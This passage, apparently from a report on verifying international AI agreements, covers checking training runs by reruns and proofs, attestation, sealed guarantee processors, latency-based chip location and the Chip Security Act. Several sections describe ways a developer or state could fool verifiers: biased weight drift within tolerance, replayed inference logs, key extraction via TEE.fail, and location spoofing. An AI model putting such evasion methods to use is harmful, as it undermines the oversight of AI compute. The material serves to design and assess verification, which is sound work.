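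They also found a test for invented checkpoints. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The advantage on text from segment 7 should therefore be largest at the checkpoint that ends segment 7. The verifier can look for this pattern in every segment using 1% of the text. This test and the check on the seed together take about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

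Choi and colleagues did their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and also tested public checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The test exposed a log that joined two different runs, and one with invented checkpoints in the middle. It could also detect when the developer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

The test can't find extra data that the developer left out of the log, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try. Rerunning the segment that contains the extra data reveals it. In one experiment, adding 5% of undeclared computer code to a single segment produced a noticeable difference. But Choi and colleagues admit their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The memory effect also seems weaker near the end of training, which is when developers usually fine-tune.

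The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning. The model produces its attempts at tasks during the run, so nobody can commit to them beforehand. This is a serious gap because such training can use a lot of computing power.

### Why an honest rerun gives a different answer

A rerun can differ from the original even when everyone is honest, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

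Real chips keep more digits, but they divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips divide them differently. Even identical chips may give different results if the developer spreads the model over four of them instead of two. Donaghy and colleagues describe other causes: some chips round once where others round twice, and Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero.

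These differences accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. They also get worse as developers switch to less precise numbers to save money. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that using four chips instead of two changed 18 times as many of a model's predicted words with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

The verifier's simplest remedy is to accept small differences between the weights she computes and the declared ones. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two sets of weights by roughly the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small enough.

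A developer could cheat while staying within the verifier's tolerance. Suppose the weights move one unit in each segment, honest reruns differ by about 0.01, and the verifier accepts anything up to 0.02. If the honest errors point in random directions, they add up to only about 0.3 units over 1,000 segments. The developer could instead push the weights 0.02 units in the same direction every time and still pass every segment. Those pushes would total 20 units, unless later training undid some of them. A stricter tolerance would limit how far the developer could move the weights, but the verifier would reject more honest segments.

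### Making reruns identical

The other remedy is to make reruns match exactly, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this by training at higher numerical precision than they needed, rounding the results, and recording which way they rounded borderline values. Three types of Nvidia chip then gave identical results. The largest model they trained had 117 million parameters.

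Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further in September 2026 by releasing a whole training run that anyone can check. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order on all the hardware it supports, and keeps the data in the same order however many chips the developer uses. Someone with a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can repeat any step and should get exactly the published result.

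No one person could realistically repeat the whole run this way, so Gensyn wants many people to check different steps. They would cover more of the run by dividing it among themselves than by choosing steps at random, because 1,000 random checks of a run with 1,000 segments would miss about 37% of the segments. Public checking also requires Gensyn to publish its data, code and checkpoints, which most AI companies wouldn't do.

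Rhyner and colleagues have a method that doesn't require numbers to be added in a fixed order. A sum of prices in whole pence is the same in any order if the calculator has enough digits. Similarly, in the 4-bit format they use, the products in a sum are whole multiples of a small unit. If their sizes total less than 2²⁴ units, about 16.8 million, the chip never has to round. In a test run, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met this condition. The software identifies results that the chip is certain to have calculated exactly and uses a slower, exact method for the rest.

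| Method | Which reruns match exactly | Demonstrated on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three models of Nvidia chip | 117 million parameters | Less than cryptographic proofs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | 1.61 billion parameters, whole run | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual running time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia, with the work divided in different ways | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | 12% to 60% more time with larger inputs |

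The running time for Gensyn's method comes from Rhyner and colleagues, who compare it with ordinary 16-bit training. They compare their own method with ordinary 4-bit training, and say it is still faster than 16-bit training with the larger inputs. If training took 12% to 60% longer, the example run of 29 days would take about three to 18 more days.

Exact reruns add much less overhead if the verifier uses the same chips as the developer, arranged in the same way. Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead of one such system, Megatron Core, as only 2%. Some developers may want exact reruns anyway, because they make faults easier to find. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model give identical results from beginning to end.

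Exact reruns should also help with reinforcement learning. A verifier with the right checkpoint and seed could regenerate the model's attempts instead of relying on the developer's copy. If the model searched the web or used other outside tools, the verifier would also need trustworthy recordings of what those tools returned.

But a verifier who reruns 59 segments exactly is no more likely to have picked the single false one.

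### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could cover every step of a run, including a short one at the end, without revealing the data or the weights. Like the warhead test that hides the design, it is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else. The developer would produce one roughly as follows:

1. It commits to the data and the starting weights.
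2. It writes each training step as a long list of equations made of additions and multiplications.
3. It does the training and commits to all the intermediate numbers.
4. It combines the equations into a few very long formulas, which the verifier tests at random points.
5. It sends the verifier a short proof that the formulas hold at those points.

A verifier can test millions of equations at one random point because two different polynomials have the same value at relatively few points. If each has a degree of at most a million, they agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks from 10¹⁸ possible points, a false formula has at most a one in 10¹² chance of passing.

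These proofs take a great deal of computing. An early system, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), needed tens of seconds to prove the training calculations for a network of 10 million parameters, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that a later system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes per step on an image-recognition model called VGG-11. The training step itself would probably take well under a second on a modern chip, so the proof takes perhaps a thousand times as long or more. Proving 10,000 steps at that speed would take 104 days.

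Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer changes only a small set of added weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 seconds to prove in the smaller of two settings, so 10,000 steps would take about two days at that rate. A laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. Such proofs would help verify late changes that the developer declares, but they can't reveal fine-tuning that the developer keeps secret.

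The largest recent figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations its benchmark covered. But the system is a private test of the finished model. It proves how well the model predicts certain text, not how the developer trained it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as still prototypes, because training lasts so long and each step depends on the one before. A treaty on leading models couldn't rely on them now. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a less demanding method, a public record of hashes that anyone can check, but the verifier has to trust that the hashing was correct.

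### Checking work done for customers

The verifier can also use reruns to check a company's claim about how much work its chips did for customers. The company commits to a log of questions, answers and seeds, and the verifier reruns a random sample of the questions on the declared model.

Numerical differences are a problem here too. To save time, companies process many customers' questions in one batch, and the batch's size can affect the rounding. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often this alone changed the next token (a word or part of a word). For two Llama models, it happened between 0.3% and 0.6% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, a 1,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being reproduced exactly. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may also change.

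The verifier can avoid most of this problem by giving the declared model the recorded answer and checking, for each word, whether the model would have produced that word after the recorded words that precede it. A log from the declared model will then have a few scattered mismatches, whereas a log from a different model should have many more.

*DiFR* (2025) used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters to test a method based on such comparisons. The method reliably detected, for example, when a model was run with less precise numbers than declared. But when the honest answers came from a mixture of chips and software, it sometimes missed smaller differences, such as a slight change in how randomly the model chooses words.

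Exact matches may be easier to get when running a trained model than when training one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that answers were identical when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips were the same. This held for several AI model families, including DeepSeek and Kimi, though some that used whole-number formats still varied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) got one important part of the calculation to match across three generations of Nvidia chips.

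Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the company did the work when it said it did. The company could copy old answers into the log many times and use the chips this frees for something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes giving the verifier a record of the data centre's traffic, which would make this harder.

### A data centre that both sides trust

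The verifier needs the weights, data and code to rerun a segment, and these are what the developer most wants to protect. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep them secret. A company might trust its own government to do so, but no state is likely to trust a rival.

The verifier would learn no more from watching the developer do the reruns on its own machines than from watching the original training. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise for when the verifier can't afford suitable hardware. The developer reruns the segment itself and saves checkpoints much closer together, and the verifier repeats only a few of the short stretches between them. This takes the verifier little computation, but because she repeats so few stretches, she could easily miss one that the developer falsified.

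Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that the developer and the verifier both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its files. Later it brings the files to the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and reports whether they passed. The cluster can also check whether the developer followed the rules, for instance by searching the data for forbidden material or testing the model.

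If the cluster reports only "pass" or "fail" for each of 59 segments, the verifier receives at most 59 bits of information, compared with trillions in the checkpoints. Both sides would still need to read the software beforehand. Otherwise, a dishonest verifier could write a program that reported "fail" whenever the model had a certain design, and so learn part of the secret.

The hardware is a harder problem, because each side has the same reasons to distrust it as it has to distrust the machines for checking warheads. The two sides could buy the chips together, pick some at random to take apart, guard the building jointly and destroy the storage afterwards. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved engineering problems includes building such clusters and detecting data and code designed to fool a rerun. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that partial reruns in such a cluster were one to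 five years away.

The cluster would also have to be fairly large. The 5,000 chips in the earlier example would spend more than a month checking a single run. If reruns matched only on identical hardware, the cluster would need the same type of chip that each developer used. Shavit notes that companies would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Undeclared runs and mislabelled data

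A perfect rerun confirms that the declared calculation gives the declared weights, but it can't show that the company didn't do another calculation on other chips, or on the same chips a week later. To rule that out, the verifier still has to account for the company's computing time.

Reruns can make that accounting more accurate. If the company says a segment kept 100,000 chips busy for 42 minutes, 5,000 of the same chips should need about 14 hours. If they finish in 12 hours, the company may have exaggerated the work to hide something else, or the larger cluster may have lost more time passing data between chips.

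False information about where data came from is harder to detect. Suppose a treaty forbids training on text written by a certain banned model, and a company trains on a million pages of it, labelled as ordinary web pages. Every segment will still match, because who wrote the pages doesn't affect the arithmetic. Similarly, Woo Suk Hwang's laboratory produced authentic DNA measurements from mislabelled tubes.

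The verifier can compare a sample of the pages with copies in public web archives, or ask a publisher whether it sold the company a collection of books. If the company says its own staff wrote the text, there may be no outside copy, and she would have to question the staff or look for records showing that a model produced it.

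## Chips and devices that report their own use

Reruns depend on files the developer supplied and can't reveal other work the same chips did. Chips, or devices attached to them, could help with both problems if they kept a record that their owner couldn't falsify. Such a record is difficult to make because the owner has the hardware in their own building for years.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone far away check which hardware and software a computer is running. It relies on digital signatures. A device that holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

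1. The maker puts a private key inside the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier has to trust the maker not to keep a copy of the private key or certify fake chips.
2. When the computer starts, the hardware hashes the software as it loads. These hashes are called a measurement. The verifier has to trust that the measurement covers all the software that matters.
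3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The number prevents the owner from sending an old report again. The verifier has to trust that nobody has extracted the key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hashes of approved software. She has to trust whoever examined that software, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does.

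For a training run, the record also has to cover data and code that the developer loads later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab does this. Keys in the server's processor and the AI chip sign both a record of the starting software and a temporary key, which then signs everything loaded for training. The developer gives its logs to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures. But the developer can restart the same chips with software that keeps no record, so the auditor still has to account for how the chips were used at other times.

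Cloud companies use attestation to reassure customers who rent their computers. These customers worry mainly about hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company guards the building on their behalf. Under a treaty, the state under suspicion guards the building. It can take a chip to a laboratory, work on it for months and destroy a hundred others while learning how to open it.

Attestation also doesn't show who has the computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the technology company Ritual, points out that anyone could run Google's published startup software in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Intel plans to let operators sign a statement that they control a particular machine. This would help a customer who trusts Google, but a treaty verifier would need the signature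 of an inspector who had seen the machine.

### Keys extracted for under $1,000

In 2025 university researchers published three attacks on these protections: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the computer. The first two work only on systems with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on systems with current memory.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail team extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's attestation for AI chips relies on those processors, so the researchers could run AI work without protection and still pass the check. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. According to the forum post, the attack took about 15 minutes, and Intel's checking software gave its highest rating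 to a forged report whose measurements were nonsense.

The makers don't regard this as a fault they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, as Intel did on the two earlier attacks. This is fairly reasonable for a cloud customer, since intruders rarely get into a guarded data centre. But according to the forum post, software updates can't remove the weakness, so it will last as long as the processors do.

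A state could repeat such an attack on a large scale. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips with eight to a server has 12,500 servers. If nobody was checking the servers, 20 technicians spending 15 minutes on each one could extract the keys from all of them in about four working weeks.

Petrie and Aarne had concluded some months before these attacks that attestation on existing chips was probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They thought it might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. For verification between states, they would combine it with seals, extra sensors and intelligence work until better hardware was available. The attacks strengthen their argument, since a university team could carry them out cheaply. A treaty shouldn't rely on a signed report from a chip unless an independent party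 has made sure that nobody has opened the server.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler computer, the guarantee processor. They call the design FlexHEG, after the paper's title. In one version it would work roughly as follows:

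1. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read the chip's memory.
2. The owner's software declares each calculation, and the guarantee processor repeats a small sample to check the declarations.
3. The guarantee processors across the cluster combine their results.
4. They sign a short statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

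The guarantee processor can be much slower than the AI chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing blocks, and Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of them. That takes about half a percent as much computing power as the whole chip has. Because the checking happens inside the enclosure, the owner doesn't have to take his weights to a jointly trusted data centre.

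If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure wipes its secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false statements. It could also destroy the AI chip, but Petrie and Aarne think verification doesn't require this, because it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. The hardware needs to destroy itself only if it is meant to enforce a rule that the owner might later want to break.

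The enclosure is hard to build because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but someone would have to open it more often for repairs. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 has about a 98% chance of at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working when some fail.

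It is also unclear how long an enclosure would resist a government. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But these were small security processors, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They couldn't estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal if a cheat has to open thousands.

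### Devices on the network

A verifier who distrusts the chips can instead monitor the data passing between them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that intercept this data so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Both sides could examine the taps before installing them, and some versions would work with existing clusters. But researchers still have to work out how to tell from the traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

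Petrie and Aarne propose using the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. Some cards already contain a small processor and can encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second. A data centre can often replace one maker's card with another's.

A network card doesn't capture all the traffic between chips. On Nvidia's H100, the fast links to nearby chips carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. A card on the wider network would detect the traffic of a large training run, which needs many servers, but could miss a small run that fits inside one. Monitoring by network card therefore suits a treaty with a high compute limit better than one that also covers fine-tuning.

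Hardware could also enforce limits on the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart's plan for pods of 128 chips with slow outside connections relies on inspectors and cameras to prevent anyone from adding a faster cable. FlexHEG could provide some of this protection through encryption. The operator declares which chips will exchange data, and each guarantee processor encrypts what its chip sends and gives the key only to the processors on that list. An extra cable to a chip outside the group would then be of little use, because that chip couldn't read the data.

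Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, or about 0.5% on the slower route. Their scheme gives each chip one key for everything it sends, so someone who broke into one device could read, and perhaps fake, messages from every chip that sends data to it.

### Location from reply times

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. In general,

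maximum distance in km = 150 × reply time in milliseconds.

Light is slower in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies through fibre within a millisecond is within about 100 kilometres. The verifier should still use the higher speed, because a cheat might send the signal by radio.

Suppose an American company sells a chip to a customer in Singapore and worries that it will end up in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip between the two cities. If the chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. It could still be in Malaysia, across a narrow strait.

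A slow reply is much less informative. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a busy network. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Fast replies to several servers narrow down the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

Even so, the method can't identify a building. A timing difference of one microsecond corresponds to 150 metres, and the chip usually needs far longer than a microsecond to sign the number. The verifier can't safely subtract a typical signing time, because a cheat might have found a way to sign faster.

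The reply also shows only where the key is. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. That person could leave the key in a cheap computer in Singapore and use the chip in Shenzhen. The verifier must also control the servers that time the replies and have a way to deal with chips that don't reply. If 1% of 100,000 chips are switched off or broken on a given day, 1,000 won't reply, and somebody may have to look for them.

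Finally, a chip that really is in Singapore may still be working for a customer in China who rents it over the internet.

### What the designs would cost and how long they would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working FlexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work as follows.

| Part of the project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Adapting existing seals and enclosures to AI chips | 2 to 10 person-years |
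| Assessing existing network cards | 2 to 4 person-years |
| Designing an open guarantee processor | 10 to 40 person-years |
| Recording what the chips calculate | About 24 person-years |
| Checking those records automatically | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

They think tamper-evident enclosures could be in use within one to three years. The full system could follow in two to four years if it fits easily into existing servers. Scher and Thiergart are slightly more optimistic about one version. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

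Building the system into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the replacement would be complete between early 2029 and early 2033. These are rough estimates for hardware that nobody has built, and they assume that manufacturers cooperate.

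### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to being used than the other methods, mainly because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

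The committee's version doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee passed the bill 42 to 0 and that it mandates neither tracking technology nor a remote off switch. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which lists periodic on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so the party being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, though the department could choose to make the audits unannounced.

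The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

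Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland says the Act would require exported chips to have either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory.

The same week, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' locations for US government audits. This should make casual smuggling harder, but a customer who controls the server may be able to interfere with software that runs on it, and a government has the skill to try.

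The Act is an export control, so it would let the United States check chips its companies sold. It wouldn't cover chips China makes itself, or let China check anything in the United States.

### Back doors, sabotage and control

A buyer may fear that the reporting hardware contains a back door for spying on his work. Petrie and Aarne reply that the guarantee processor can be simple enough for its whole design to be published. Inspectors could then pick finished processors at random, scan them and compare them with the design. If 1% had been altered, scanning 299 would usually reveal at least one, and scanning that many is feasible for a small, cheap part. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and act only when two agree, so that one dishonest manufacturer couldn't produce a false statement.

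Sabotage is a more serious worry, because a device that can destroy a chip could be used against the country that bought it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive an approved update, for example every three months. Whoever approves the updates could then shut down a rival's data centres by withholding approval.

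They suggest requiring several states to approve the rules, which would make it harder for one to abuse them. But if every state must consent, any one of them could block an update. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic mode that nobody can revoke, in which chips would keep running more slowly. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in that mode without the users' cooperation. The simplest solution is to use the hardware only for verification and give it no power to stop a chip. A state could then break the treaty, but others would find out and could respond.

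Existing chips don't have guarantee processors and will be in use for years. Network devices and enclosures added later could cover some of these chips, and inspectors could count the rest.

The hardest objection to answer is probably that companies from one country control the chips. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, and China has little reason to trust their certificates. The forum post suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the basic secrets of every processor they ship, and that the US government could secretly order them to hand these over. The post describes this as speculative, but a foreign government would have to consider it.

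Petrie and colleagues propose letting other countries examine the existing design and take apart sample parts, then replacing that design with one developed under international supervision. This could work for the guarantee processor, since the states could make it in a factory that all of them monitor. It would work less well for attestation built into the AI chip, because the manufacturer will want to keep the chip's design secret. Any state that can make its own chips could also leave the system by making them without the device.

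Even perfect hardware can't detect the purpose of a calculation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses, where the chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Who checks the seals

Most of these designs still need inspectors. A network tap is useless if the operator has run another cable around it, and a signed report or a location check is unreliable if someone has taken the cryptographic key. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely heavily on locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. A camera or seal provides evidence only if someone trustworthy examines it.

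Checking the seals takes far fewer people than watching the work. Suppose a state has opened 5% of the 12,500 servers in the example cluster. An inspector will usually find a broken seal by examining 59 servers at random, or 119 if a technician has repaired half of the broken seals too well for her to notice. Such repairs are a realistic concern, since Petrie and Aarne note that people reportedly defeated some seals used during the Cold War.

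Repairs would create much more work. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, about a third of the servers will have at least one failed chip that year, so technicians might have to open about 80 servers a week. Each repair is an opportunity to extract a key or replace a part. An inspector could watch the repairs and put on new seals, or the operator could leave broken chips in place until the inspector's next visit.
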